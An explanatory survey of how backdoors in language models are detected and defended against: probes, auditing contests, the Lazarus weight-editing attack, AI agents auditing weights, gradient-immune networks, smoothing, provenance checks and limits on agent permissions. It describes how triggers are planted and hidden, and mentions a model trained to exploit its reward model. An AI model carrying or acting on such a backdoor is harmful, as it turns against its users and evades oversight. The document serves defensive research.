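A probe measures a model's internal values while the model is running. In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built probes for the original sleeper agents. They recorded the values in a middle part of the network after short exchanges in which the model answered "yes" or "no" to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous. They then subtracted the average values for one answer from the average for the other to get a direction v. For a new prompt with internal values h, the probe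 computes the inner product ⟨v, h⟩ and raises an alarm if the result is high enough.

The probes almost perfectly separated prompts that made the model misbehave from prompts that did not, with an AUC above 0.99, even though the researchers had built them without using any triggered prompts.

A probe like this monitors a model in use, but it doesn't show whether a downloaded model has a backdoor, because nothing unusual happens inside the model until the trigger arrives. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that probes therefore need prompts that activate the backdoor. A good probe could still be valuable to a company for screening every request, which is the task Christiano and colleagues analysed.

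The scores may also depend more on how the backdoors were made than on deception. Researchers trained these models on many examples to switch sharply between two kinds of behaviour, which may leave an unusually clear internal signal. A model that became deceptive on its own might not have that signal.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched to French or German after a trigger, a fixed sequence of tokens. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that split a model's internal values into many features, only a few of which are active at once. These features separated prompts with the trigger from ordinary ones nearly perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the model's response. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch, and turning some of them on produced French or German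 without the trigger.

Probes thus score highly on models other than Anthropic's. A high score doesn't show that a probe has detected the bad behaviour, since it may only have detected a strange string of tokens. The triggers had again been planted deliberately, and the researchers knew them in advance, so the experiment doesn't show whether probes would detect deception that nobody planted.

According to the work on neuron pruning, when a backdoor makes a model comply with harmful requests, the trigger moves the model's internal values for a harmful request close to those for a harmless one. A probe designed to detect signs of danger might therefore miss a harmful request when the trigger is present, although the paper does not test Anthropic's probes.

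### Contests and blind audits

The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge had a track for language models. The organisers planted many triggers in each model, each of which made the model produce a particular harmful text. They gave entrants the texts and asked them to find the triggers.

The best entrants found inputs that produced the bad texts nearly every time, but these were rarely the planted triggers. They recovered only about 16% of the planted triggers by the contest's measure of overlap, about the same as guessing random sentences in the right style. A language model, like an image classifier, has natural weaknesses, and a search for any input that produces the bad text finds those first. Finding such an input shows only that the model can be made to misbehave, which is probably also true of a clean model. Entrants also had the advantage of knowing the bad outputs, which real inspectors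 lack.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a blind audit, in which the auditors were not told what was wrong with the model. The model had been trained to exploit flaws in its reward model, a second model that scores its answers during training. Three of four teams, all with access to the weights and the training data, identified this hidden objective. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model, and it failed. Access clearly helped, but because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, the audit does not show how much the weights alone would have helped. A hidden objective also affects many ordinary answers, so it should be easier to notice than a backdoor that does nothing until its trigger appears.

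Later in 2026, *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* tested an AI model as an auditor that had only the weights to inspect. The auditor received two adapters, which are small sets of additional weights that change how a language model behaves. One was ordinary, and the other had a backdoor that made the language model insert malicious links or refuse every request. The auditor had to identify the backdoored adapter by reading the numbers, without running any code.

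OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra picked the right adapter in 13 of 32 cases, and in 17 of 32 when it was allowed to reason for longer. Random guessing would average 16. It did not name the trigger word or the behaviour in any of the 64 attempts. A smaller open model, Qwen3.8-27B, did no better than chance either. According to the paper, other researchers have recently reported success at comparable tasks, but with much smaller networks or with auditors that could run Python.

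### Lazarus and AI agents as weight auditors

AI auditors that can use tools have done much better, at least against one kind of backdoor. In November 2026, Microsoft researchers published a technique called Lazarus, which plants a backdoor by editing the weights directly. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* reports that changing fewer than ten neurons, the individual units of a network, was enough. The researchers chose neurons that rarely affect the model's output, so the edited model behaves normally until the trigger appears. It then issues a command the attacker chose, which an agent with terminal access would run. The trigger could be as ordinary as a change of date. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in an attack.

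Lazarus probably also evades the scanner that extracts memorised training data from models, though nobody has reported testing this. The attacker does not train the whole model on poisoned examples, so the model may have memorised little poisoned data.

Microsoft suggested using advanced AI agents to check models for such edits. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, pointed out that Microsoft's article gave no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs. He added that catching experimental edits does not show that a tool would catch an attacker who designed around it.

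*Lazare, veni foras* (2026) reports detection and false-alarm rates. The researchers collected 114 edited models and 103 clean ones. GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 audited all of them, each time in a fresh session of at most two hours. The auditors could inspect the weights and run the model, but did not have the original weights, the trigger, or any hint about where an edit might be. They had to answer "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined". Four audits failed and appear in the table as no decision.

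| Auditor | Type of model | Judged tampered | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Astra's distinguishing advantage is about 0.72 and Opus 5.5's is about 0.54. Both are high for auditors that had never seen the attack. Astra never declared a model clean, so it can warn a customer of a backdoor but can't assure them that there isn't one. Opus 5.5 did declare some models clean, and 47 of those verdicts were wrong.

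If one model in 1,000 on a download site had such an edit, only about 7% of Astra's alarms would be correct. A clean verdict from Opus 5.5 would reduce the chance of an edit from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,300. Both figures assume that the rates on this collection hold elsewhere. Astra's figure is also uncertain because it relies on a single false alarm among 103 models.

The researchers also built a detector that uses five measurements of the neurons' weights and no AI auditor. Two of the measurements came from studying how the AI auditors had recognised edits, and three from knowing how Lazarus constructs them. On a test set, the detector caught 32 of 35 edited models and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. With only the two measurements taken from the auditors, it still caught 32 but wrongly flagged 10 clean models.

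These results probably overstate how well the detector would do against other attacks. The 114 edited models are all variants of three base models, and most differ only in the settings the researchers used. The researchers split the collection by individual model, so the training set will have included close relatives of the test models. *Lazare, veni foras* acknowledges that the detector has only been tested on this family of edits. Kirkwood's objection about an attacker who designs around the scanner therefore still stands, although his complaint about missing rates no longer applies. At two hours per model, each auditor would need at most 434 hours of agent time for the whole collection, but the same rate would be expensive for a site with hundreds of thousands of models.

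The paper also mentions that AI coding agents helped to develop the attack, so the same kind of tool can work for either party.

Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, told Help Net Security that frontier agents can spot the edits if someone asks them to look, but that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". He said reliable detection requires comparison with the original, unmodified weights. The audit results support him, because the better of the two auditors missed more than a quarter of the edited models when it did not have the originals.

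### When the starting model is available

If nobody was supposed to change the model, any difference from the original weights is suspicious. But if the supplier has fine-tuned it for a legitimate purpose, the inspector has to decide whether the differences look normal. According to Microsoft's guidance, ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights broadly, while an edit like Lazarus makes large changes to a few groups of weights. A backdoor added by fine-tuning would not necessarily stand out this way.

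*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector for this harder case. It computes a score from the changes that fine-tuning made and compares it with a threshold based on clean fine-tuned models. The researchers originally measured its false-alarm rate only on models trained with the same settings. When they trained two clean models at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, both scored above the threshold, at 1.05 and 1.06 times its value.

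They fixed this by rescaling each model's changes to a typical size before comparing them. The detector then flagged none of six clean models, down from two, and still caught every backdoored model in a run of 50 suspects. Attempts to camouflage the backdoor did not change the scores, because the strongest signal was in layers the camouflage did not touch. An attacker who knew this would presumably try to camouflage those layers too.

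Backdoored models exceeded the detection threshold by a smaller margin when the detector was used on models other than the one it was developed on. Backdoored SmolLM2 models scored between 2.2 and 12.3 times the threshold, but the lowest-scoring backdoored Qwen model scored 1.34 times the threshold, which for Qwen was set using a single clean model. Even a correct alarm does not identify the trigger, and the paper calls identifying it the hard problem.

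### The tools compared

| Tool | Access needed | Backdoors tested | Result | Untested or unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues | Model files | Deployment tag with a fixed phrase; year with insecure code | Caught 36 of 41 and 5 of 6; no false alarms on 13 clean models with the fixed-phrase score | Poisoning through web text, triggers without fixed wording, false alarms for the code score |
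| Anthropic's probes (2024) | Internal values while the model runs | The original sleeper agents | AUC above 0.99 | Deception that nobody planted |
| Features in *LLM Forensics* | Internal values, plus known triggers | Switches to French or German | Near-perfect separation of triggered prompts | Triggers that the inspector does not know |
| GPT-6 Astra in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* | Adapter weights only, no tools | Malicious links; refusal of all requests | 13 and 17 right out of 32, about chance | The same task with tools |
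| GPT-6 Astra in *Lazare, veni foras* | Full weights and tools, no original | Lazarus edits | Caught 83 of 114; 1 false alarm on 103 clean models | Other kinds of edit, attackers who adapt |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in *Lazare, veni foras* | The same | Lazarus edits | Caught 64 of 114; 2 false alarms on 103 | The same |
| Five-measurement detector in *Lazare, veni foras* | Full weights, plus examples of edited models | Lazarus edits | Caught 32 of 35; 3 false alarms on 31 | Edits unlike those it learned from |
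| Detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | Weights before and after fine-tuning, plus clean fine-tuned models | Backdoors trained into small models | After rescaling, caught all in one run; no false alarms on 6 clean models | Larger models, a threshold based on more clean models |

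## Protection that does not depend on finding the backdoor

A customer can guard against a backdoor without knowing whether the model has one. They can train the model further, change how they query it, demand proof of how the supplier made it, or restrict what it can do. Some of these measures have mathematical guarantees, but most of the guarantees hold only under conditions that real models and data don't meet.

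### Further training

Further training is the easiest remedy to try. A short run of gradient descent might break a backdoor the customer can't detect, and it takes far less compute than training a new model. Results on trained models are mixed. Triggers in language models have often survived safety training, and Choudhary and colleagues judge fine-tuning unreliable as a defence on its own.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that an attacker can make a network immune to gradient descent. The construction combines three identical copies of any network that gives a yes-or-no answer, all reading the same input. A final unit adds up the three answers, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, and outputs yes if the total is at least 1.5. The copies always agree, so the new network gives the same answers as the original. It is about three times as large and one layer deeper.

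Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how much the error would change if that weight alone moved slightly. In the tripled network, moving one weight can change the answer of at most one copy, and the other two outvote it. Small changes to the final unit also have no effect, because its total is always 0 or 3, so a threshold of 1.4 or 1.6 gives the same result as 1.5. The gradient is therefore zero for every weight, whatever data the customer uses and however they score the outputs, and gradient descent leaves the network unchanged.

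Nobody would build such a network for honest reasons. An inspector who found three copies of the same block of weights could delete two of them and the voting step, then train the remaining copy in the usual way. Many training recipes also shrink every weight slightly at each step regardless of the network's errors, and the theorem doesn't cover such training.

More worryingly, according to the same paper, most natural versions of the signature-based backdoor resist further training even without tripling. The customer's examples contain no valid signatures, so the signature check rejects them all. If the check ends in a ReLU or threshold unit, its output stays at zero when its weights change slightly, so those weights also have zero gradient. The rest of the network learns normally, so the customer would see most weights change and accuracy improve, with nothing to suggest that some weights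 had not changed.

### Averaging over noisy inputs

Randomised smoothing leaves the weights alone and changes how the customer uses the model. For each input, the customer makes many copies, adds random Gaussian noise to each, and takes the model's most common answer. Vafa, in an MIT lecture of April 2026, states the standard guarantee, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of the noisy copies get the winning answer, then no change to the input shorter than

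R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed answer. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. If σ is 0.5 and 90% of the copies agree, R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. If only 55% agree, R is about 0.06.

Smoothing works well against a brittle trigger such as a signature. If the noise disturbs the signature in nearly every copy, the check rejects those copies, and the model gives its ordinary answer.

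Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a version for models that output a score between −1 and 1, in which the customer averages the scores. If h is the original model and h̃ the smoothed one, then for any two inputs x and y

|h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ (e√2 / σ) · ‖x − y‖

where e is about 2.72. This holds for every model, including one that an attacker designed to defeat it. Accuracy is harder to guarantee. If the correct score changes by at most L for each unit of change in the input, and the inputs are d numbers spread evenly over some region, smoothing adds at most 2Lσ√d to the average error. A customer who doubts those conditions can simply measure the smoothed model's accuracy on their own data.

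The guarantee is weak at practical sizes. In the paper's example, the input is d bits, the original average error is ε, L is d^(−3/4) and σ is εd^(1/4). Smoothing then at most triples the error, and an attacker has to flip on the order of √d bits to move the score by more than a quarter. But with a million bits and an ε of 0.05, the formula rules out such a move only for changes of length up to about 0.1, which is smaller than the length of 1 for a single flipped bit. Smoothing also requires more computation for each answer. By the paper's bound, estimating the average to within 0.1 with 99% confidence takes about 1,060 runs of the model.

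Smoothing fails if the trigger is larger than the noise, and the customer usually doesn't know how large the trigger is. More noise doesn't always help. In the Fourier network, adding the key reverses the output on almost every input, which should include the noisy copies. If 70% of the noisy copies of a loan application get "refuse", about 70% of the noisy copies of the triggered application get "approve". More noise only brings both shares closer to 50%, where the model is guessing.

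An attacker can also corrupt a whole neighbourhood of inputs. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a tax authority that buys a model to flag suspicious returns. The supplier has a secret list of favoured people and can make the model pass any return that closely resembles one of theirs. Noisy copies of such a return then all get the same wrong answer, so smoothing gives that answer with high confidence. These returns are so rare that the model's overall accuracy hardly changes.

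### Removal without detection

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* offers a different method, which it compares to hand washing. People can't see germs, but washing removes any that are there and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that are usually right. Suppose a calculator adds numbers correctly except on some scattered pairs, and someone wants 412 + 305. They can pick a random number, say 130, add it to the first number and subtract it from the second, and enter 542 + 175 instead. If they repeat this with fresh random numbers and take the most common result, a wrong answer for the original pair doesn't affect the result. A problem is called randomly self-reducible if any particular case can be solved by solving random cases in this way.

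Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues apply this to models. Suppose the correct loan score is a linear function of the numbers on the application: a fixed weight times each number, all added up, plus a constant. Along any straight line through the space of possible applications, such a score rises or falls at a constant rate. To score an application x*, the customer

1. picks a random application and draws the line from x* through it;
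2. picks another random application on the same line;
3. asks the model to score both, and extends the trend back to x*.

Suppose the two applications lie at distances 4 and 7 from x*, and the model scores them 20 and 29. The score rises by 3 per unit of distance, so at x* it must be 20 − 4 × 3 = 8. If x* carries a trigger, the model might score it 95, but the customer never submits x*.

The model may also be wrong about some of the random applications, so the customer repeats the procedure and takes the median. Each estimate uses two of these applications, so if the model is wrong on 1% of ordinary applications, an estimate fails at most 2% of the time. The median of 15 estimates can be wrong only if at least eight fail, and the chance of that is less than one in a billion.

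Each random application, taken by itself, has the same distribution as ordinary applications. To corrupt the estimates, an attacker would therefore have to make the model wrong on a large share of ordinary applications, which the customer would notice when testing accuracy. This protection needs only black-box access and works however well the attacker hid the backdoor. It also works when the attacker chooses x*, whereas the defences of Christiano and colleagues require a random trigger.

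Accuracy is hard to achieve because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface. If x* is at the centre of a ball in 100 dimensions, a random point in the ball has a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of lying within half a radius of x*. The two random applications therefore tend to lie far from x* and close to each other. If they are at distances 98 and 99 from x*, an error of 0.1 in one score becomes an error of nearly 10 at x*. The table gives the conditions for the three classes of function that the paper covers, where n is the number of inputs and δ is the largest error the customer will accept.

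| The correct answers are close to | How accurate the supplied model must be | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| A linear function | Within δ/(20n) on most inputs | One answer at a time, within δ |
| A polynomial of degree d | Within δ/(c·n·d²)^d on most inputs, for a constant c | One answer at a time, within δ |
| A "Fourier-heavy" function of n bits, with weights of at least τ | Wrong on at most a share (τ/12)² of inputs | A complete new yes-or-no model |

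For a linear score with 100 inputs, the supplied model has to be 2,000 times as accurate as the answers the customer wants. A refined version of the method assumes that errors in the real-world labels are harmless random noise. With n inputs, it reduces the growth in error from a factor of about n to about n^0.9, a modest gain (63 instead of 100 for 100 inputs). More usefully, it stops the attacker from pushing the average answer up or down, whereas in the basic version they can place the answer anywhere within the permitted error.

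For polynomials, the loss of accuracy is much worse, and some of it is unavoidable. The function 1 − ‖x‖² equals 1 at the centre of the unit ball, but in many dimensions it is close to 0 at nearly every random point in the ball. A customer who can only query a model at random points can hardly tell this function from one that is 0 everywhere, although the two differ by 1 at the centre.

A parity checks a chosen set of bits and gives +1 if an even number of them are set and −1 if an odd number are. Every function of n bits is a weighted sum of parities, and it is Fourier-heavy if each parity in the sum has a weight of at least τ in absolute value. Shallow decision trees are Fourier-heavy. The customer first queries the supplied model using an algorithm that Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin published in 1989, which finds the parities with large weights. The customer then estimates those weights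 again from trusted data. Every sufficiently accurate model leads to the same list of parities, so the attacker has practically no influence on the result. But the accuracy requirement is strict. For a decision tree that checks at most three bits, the supplied model can be wrong on no more than about 4 inputs in 10,000.

In each case the customer can verify the model's accuracy with a modest number of fresh examples, but they generally have to assume the structure of the correct answers. If the correct answers followed no pattern, the model's answers on other inputs would reveal nothing about the correct answer at x*, and the method could do no better than training a new model.

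The theorems cover functions so simple that a customer might not need the supplier. Someone who knew that a score was linear in 100 numbers could fit it from little more than 100 good examples. The supplier's model is more useful for rules that depend on about log n of the n bits, because researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method can learn these from random examples, while the removal procedure runs in polynomial time. The theorems also assume that inputs are uniformly distributed, which photographs and sentences are not. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and ask whether there are broader classes that suit real data. In a lecture, Vafa raises the same question for language models, asking whether natural language is randomly self-reducible "in any meaningful way".

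### Proofs of honest training

A customer could instead try to keep the backdoor out by having the supplier prove, using verifiable computation, that it ran the agreed training program on the agreed data. Anyone could check the proof much faster than they could repeat the training. If the customer's data is private, the two sides can use secure two-party computation to train the model together without the supplier learning the data.

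Such a proof rules out edits to the finished weights and secret changes to the training code. It doesn't rule out the backdoors hidden in random weights, which need only rigged random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to close this gap:

- The customer supplies the random numbers.
- The supplier proves that it drew them properly.
- Several servers generate them together. Each server commits to a random string before seeing the others, and the group then combines all the strings. The result is random if even one server is honest.

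A supplier might do much of this by publishing a short seed and expanding it with a trusted standard generator, so that anyone could recompute the numbers. The supplier could still try many seeds, but there is a negligible chance that any of them would produce weights rigged for a key the supplier had chosen.

Certified randomness doesn't protect against poisoned data. A valid proof shows that the program ran on the agreed data, including any poisoned documents in it, and Vafa stresses in the lecture that cryptography alone can't prevent poisoning. The method also requires the customer and supplier to agree on the program beforehand. This suits a customer who is only renting computing power, but one who is paying for expertise relies on the supplier to choose the program. Goldwasser and colleagues leave that harder case for future work.

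Cost is the other obstacle. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues noted that producing a proof takes considerably more work than training. In April 2026, Vafa still described these methods as "heavyweight cryptography" that needs practical work before it can handle large models. For example, if a proof cost 100 times as much as training, the proof for a $10 million training run would cost $1 billion.

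### Provenance

Provenance checks take far fewer resources, and they address the common danger that someone alters a model after an honest developer has finished it. Help Net Security reports Microsoft's warning that a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could give an attacker the access to edit weights, as in the Lazarus attack. Companies that build their own models are therefore exposed too.

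| Check | What it shows if it passes | What a dishonest developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Published hash | The file matches the one whose hash the customer has | Publish the correct hash of a backdoored file |
| Signed file | The holder of the developer's key approved exactly this file | Sign a backdoored file |
| Comparison with the declared base model | Which weights changed, and by how much | Put the backdoor in the base model |
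| Open training data | What the developer says it trained on | Include a few poisoned documents, or edit the weights afterwards |
| Reproducible training run | The published data, code and random seed do produce these weights | Put the backdoor in the data or code |

A hash is only as trustworthy as the place where the customer found it. An attacker who takes over a download page can replace both the file and the hash printed beside it. If the file is signed and the customer already has the developer's genuine public key, the attacker would also have to steal the developer's signing key.

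Comparison with a base model is the most useful of these checks for a legitimately adapted model, because an adapted model's hash will no longer match the original's. Microsoft recommends making the comparison before deployment and after every update. The customer should get the base model from its developer, because a supplier who provides both files could put the same backdoor in each, and subtracting one from the other would cancel it out.

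Open data and a reproducible training run protect better together than either does alone. Open data lets outsiders search for poisoned documents but doesn't show that the published weights came from that data. A reproducible run does show this, and it rules out later edits to the weights, although almost nobody can afford to repeat the run for a large model.

None of these checks protects the customer if the original developer is the attacker. At most, open data and a reproducible training run would force the developer to hide the backdoor in public material, and a few hundred poisoned documents among many millions are easy to miss.

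### Limits on what a deployed model may do

A customer can limit the damage a backdoor does without knowing its trigger or trusting the model's developer. Microsoft's guidance, as described by Help Net Security, is to give an AI agent only the permissions it needs, run the code it writes in an isolated environment, restrict its outgoing network traffic, and have a person approve consequential actions such as running commands or changing permissions. An agent that can't read the password file can't send it to anyone, even if it has a backdoor. These measures help much less when the model's answer is itself harmful, such as when it approves a loan it should have refused or writes code with a subtle flaw that a person then approves and installs.
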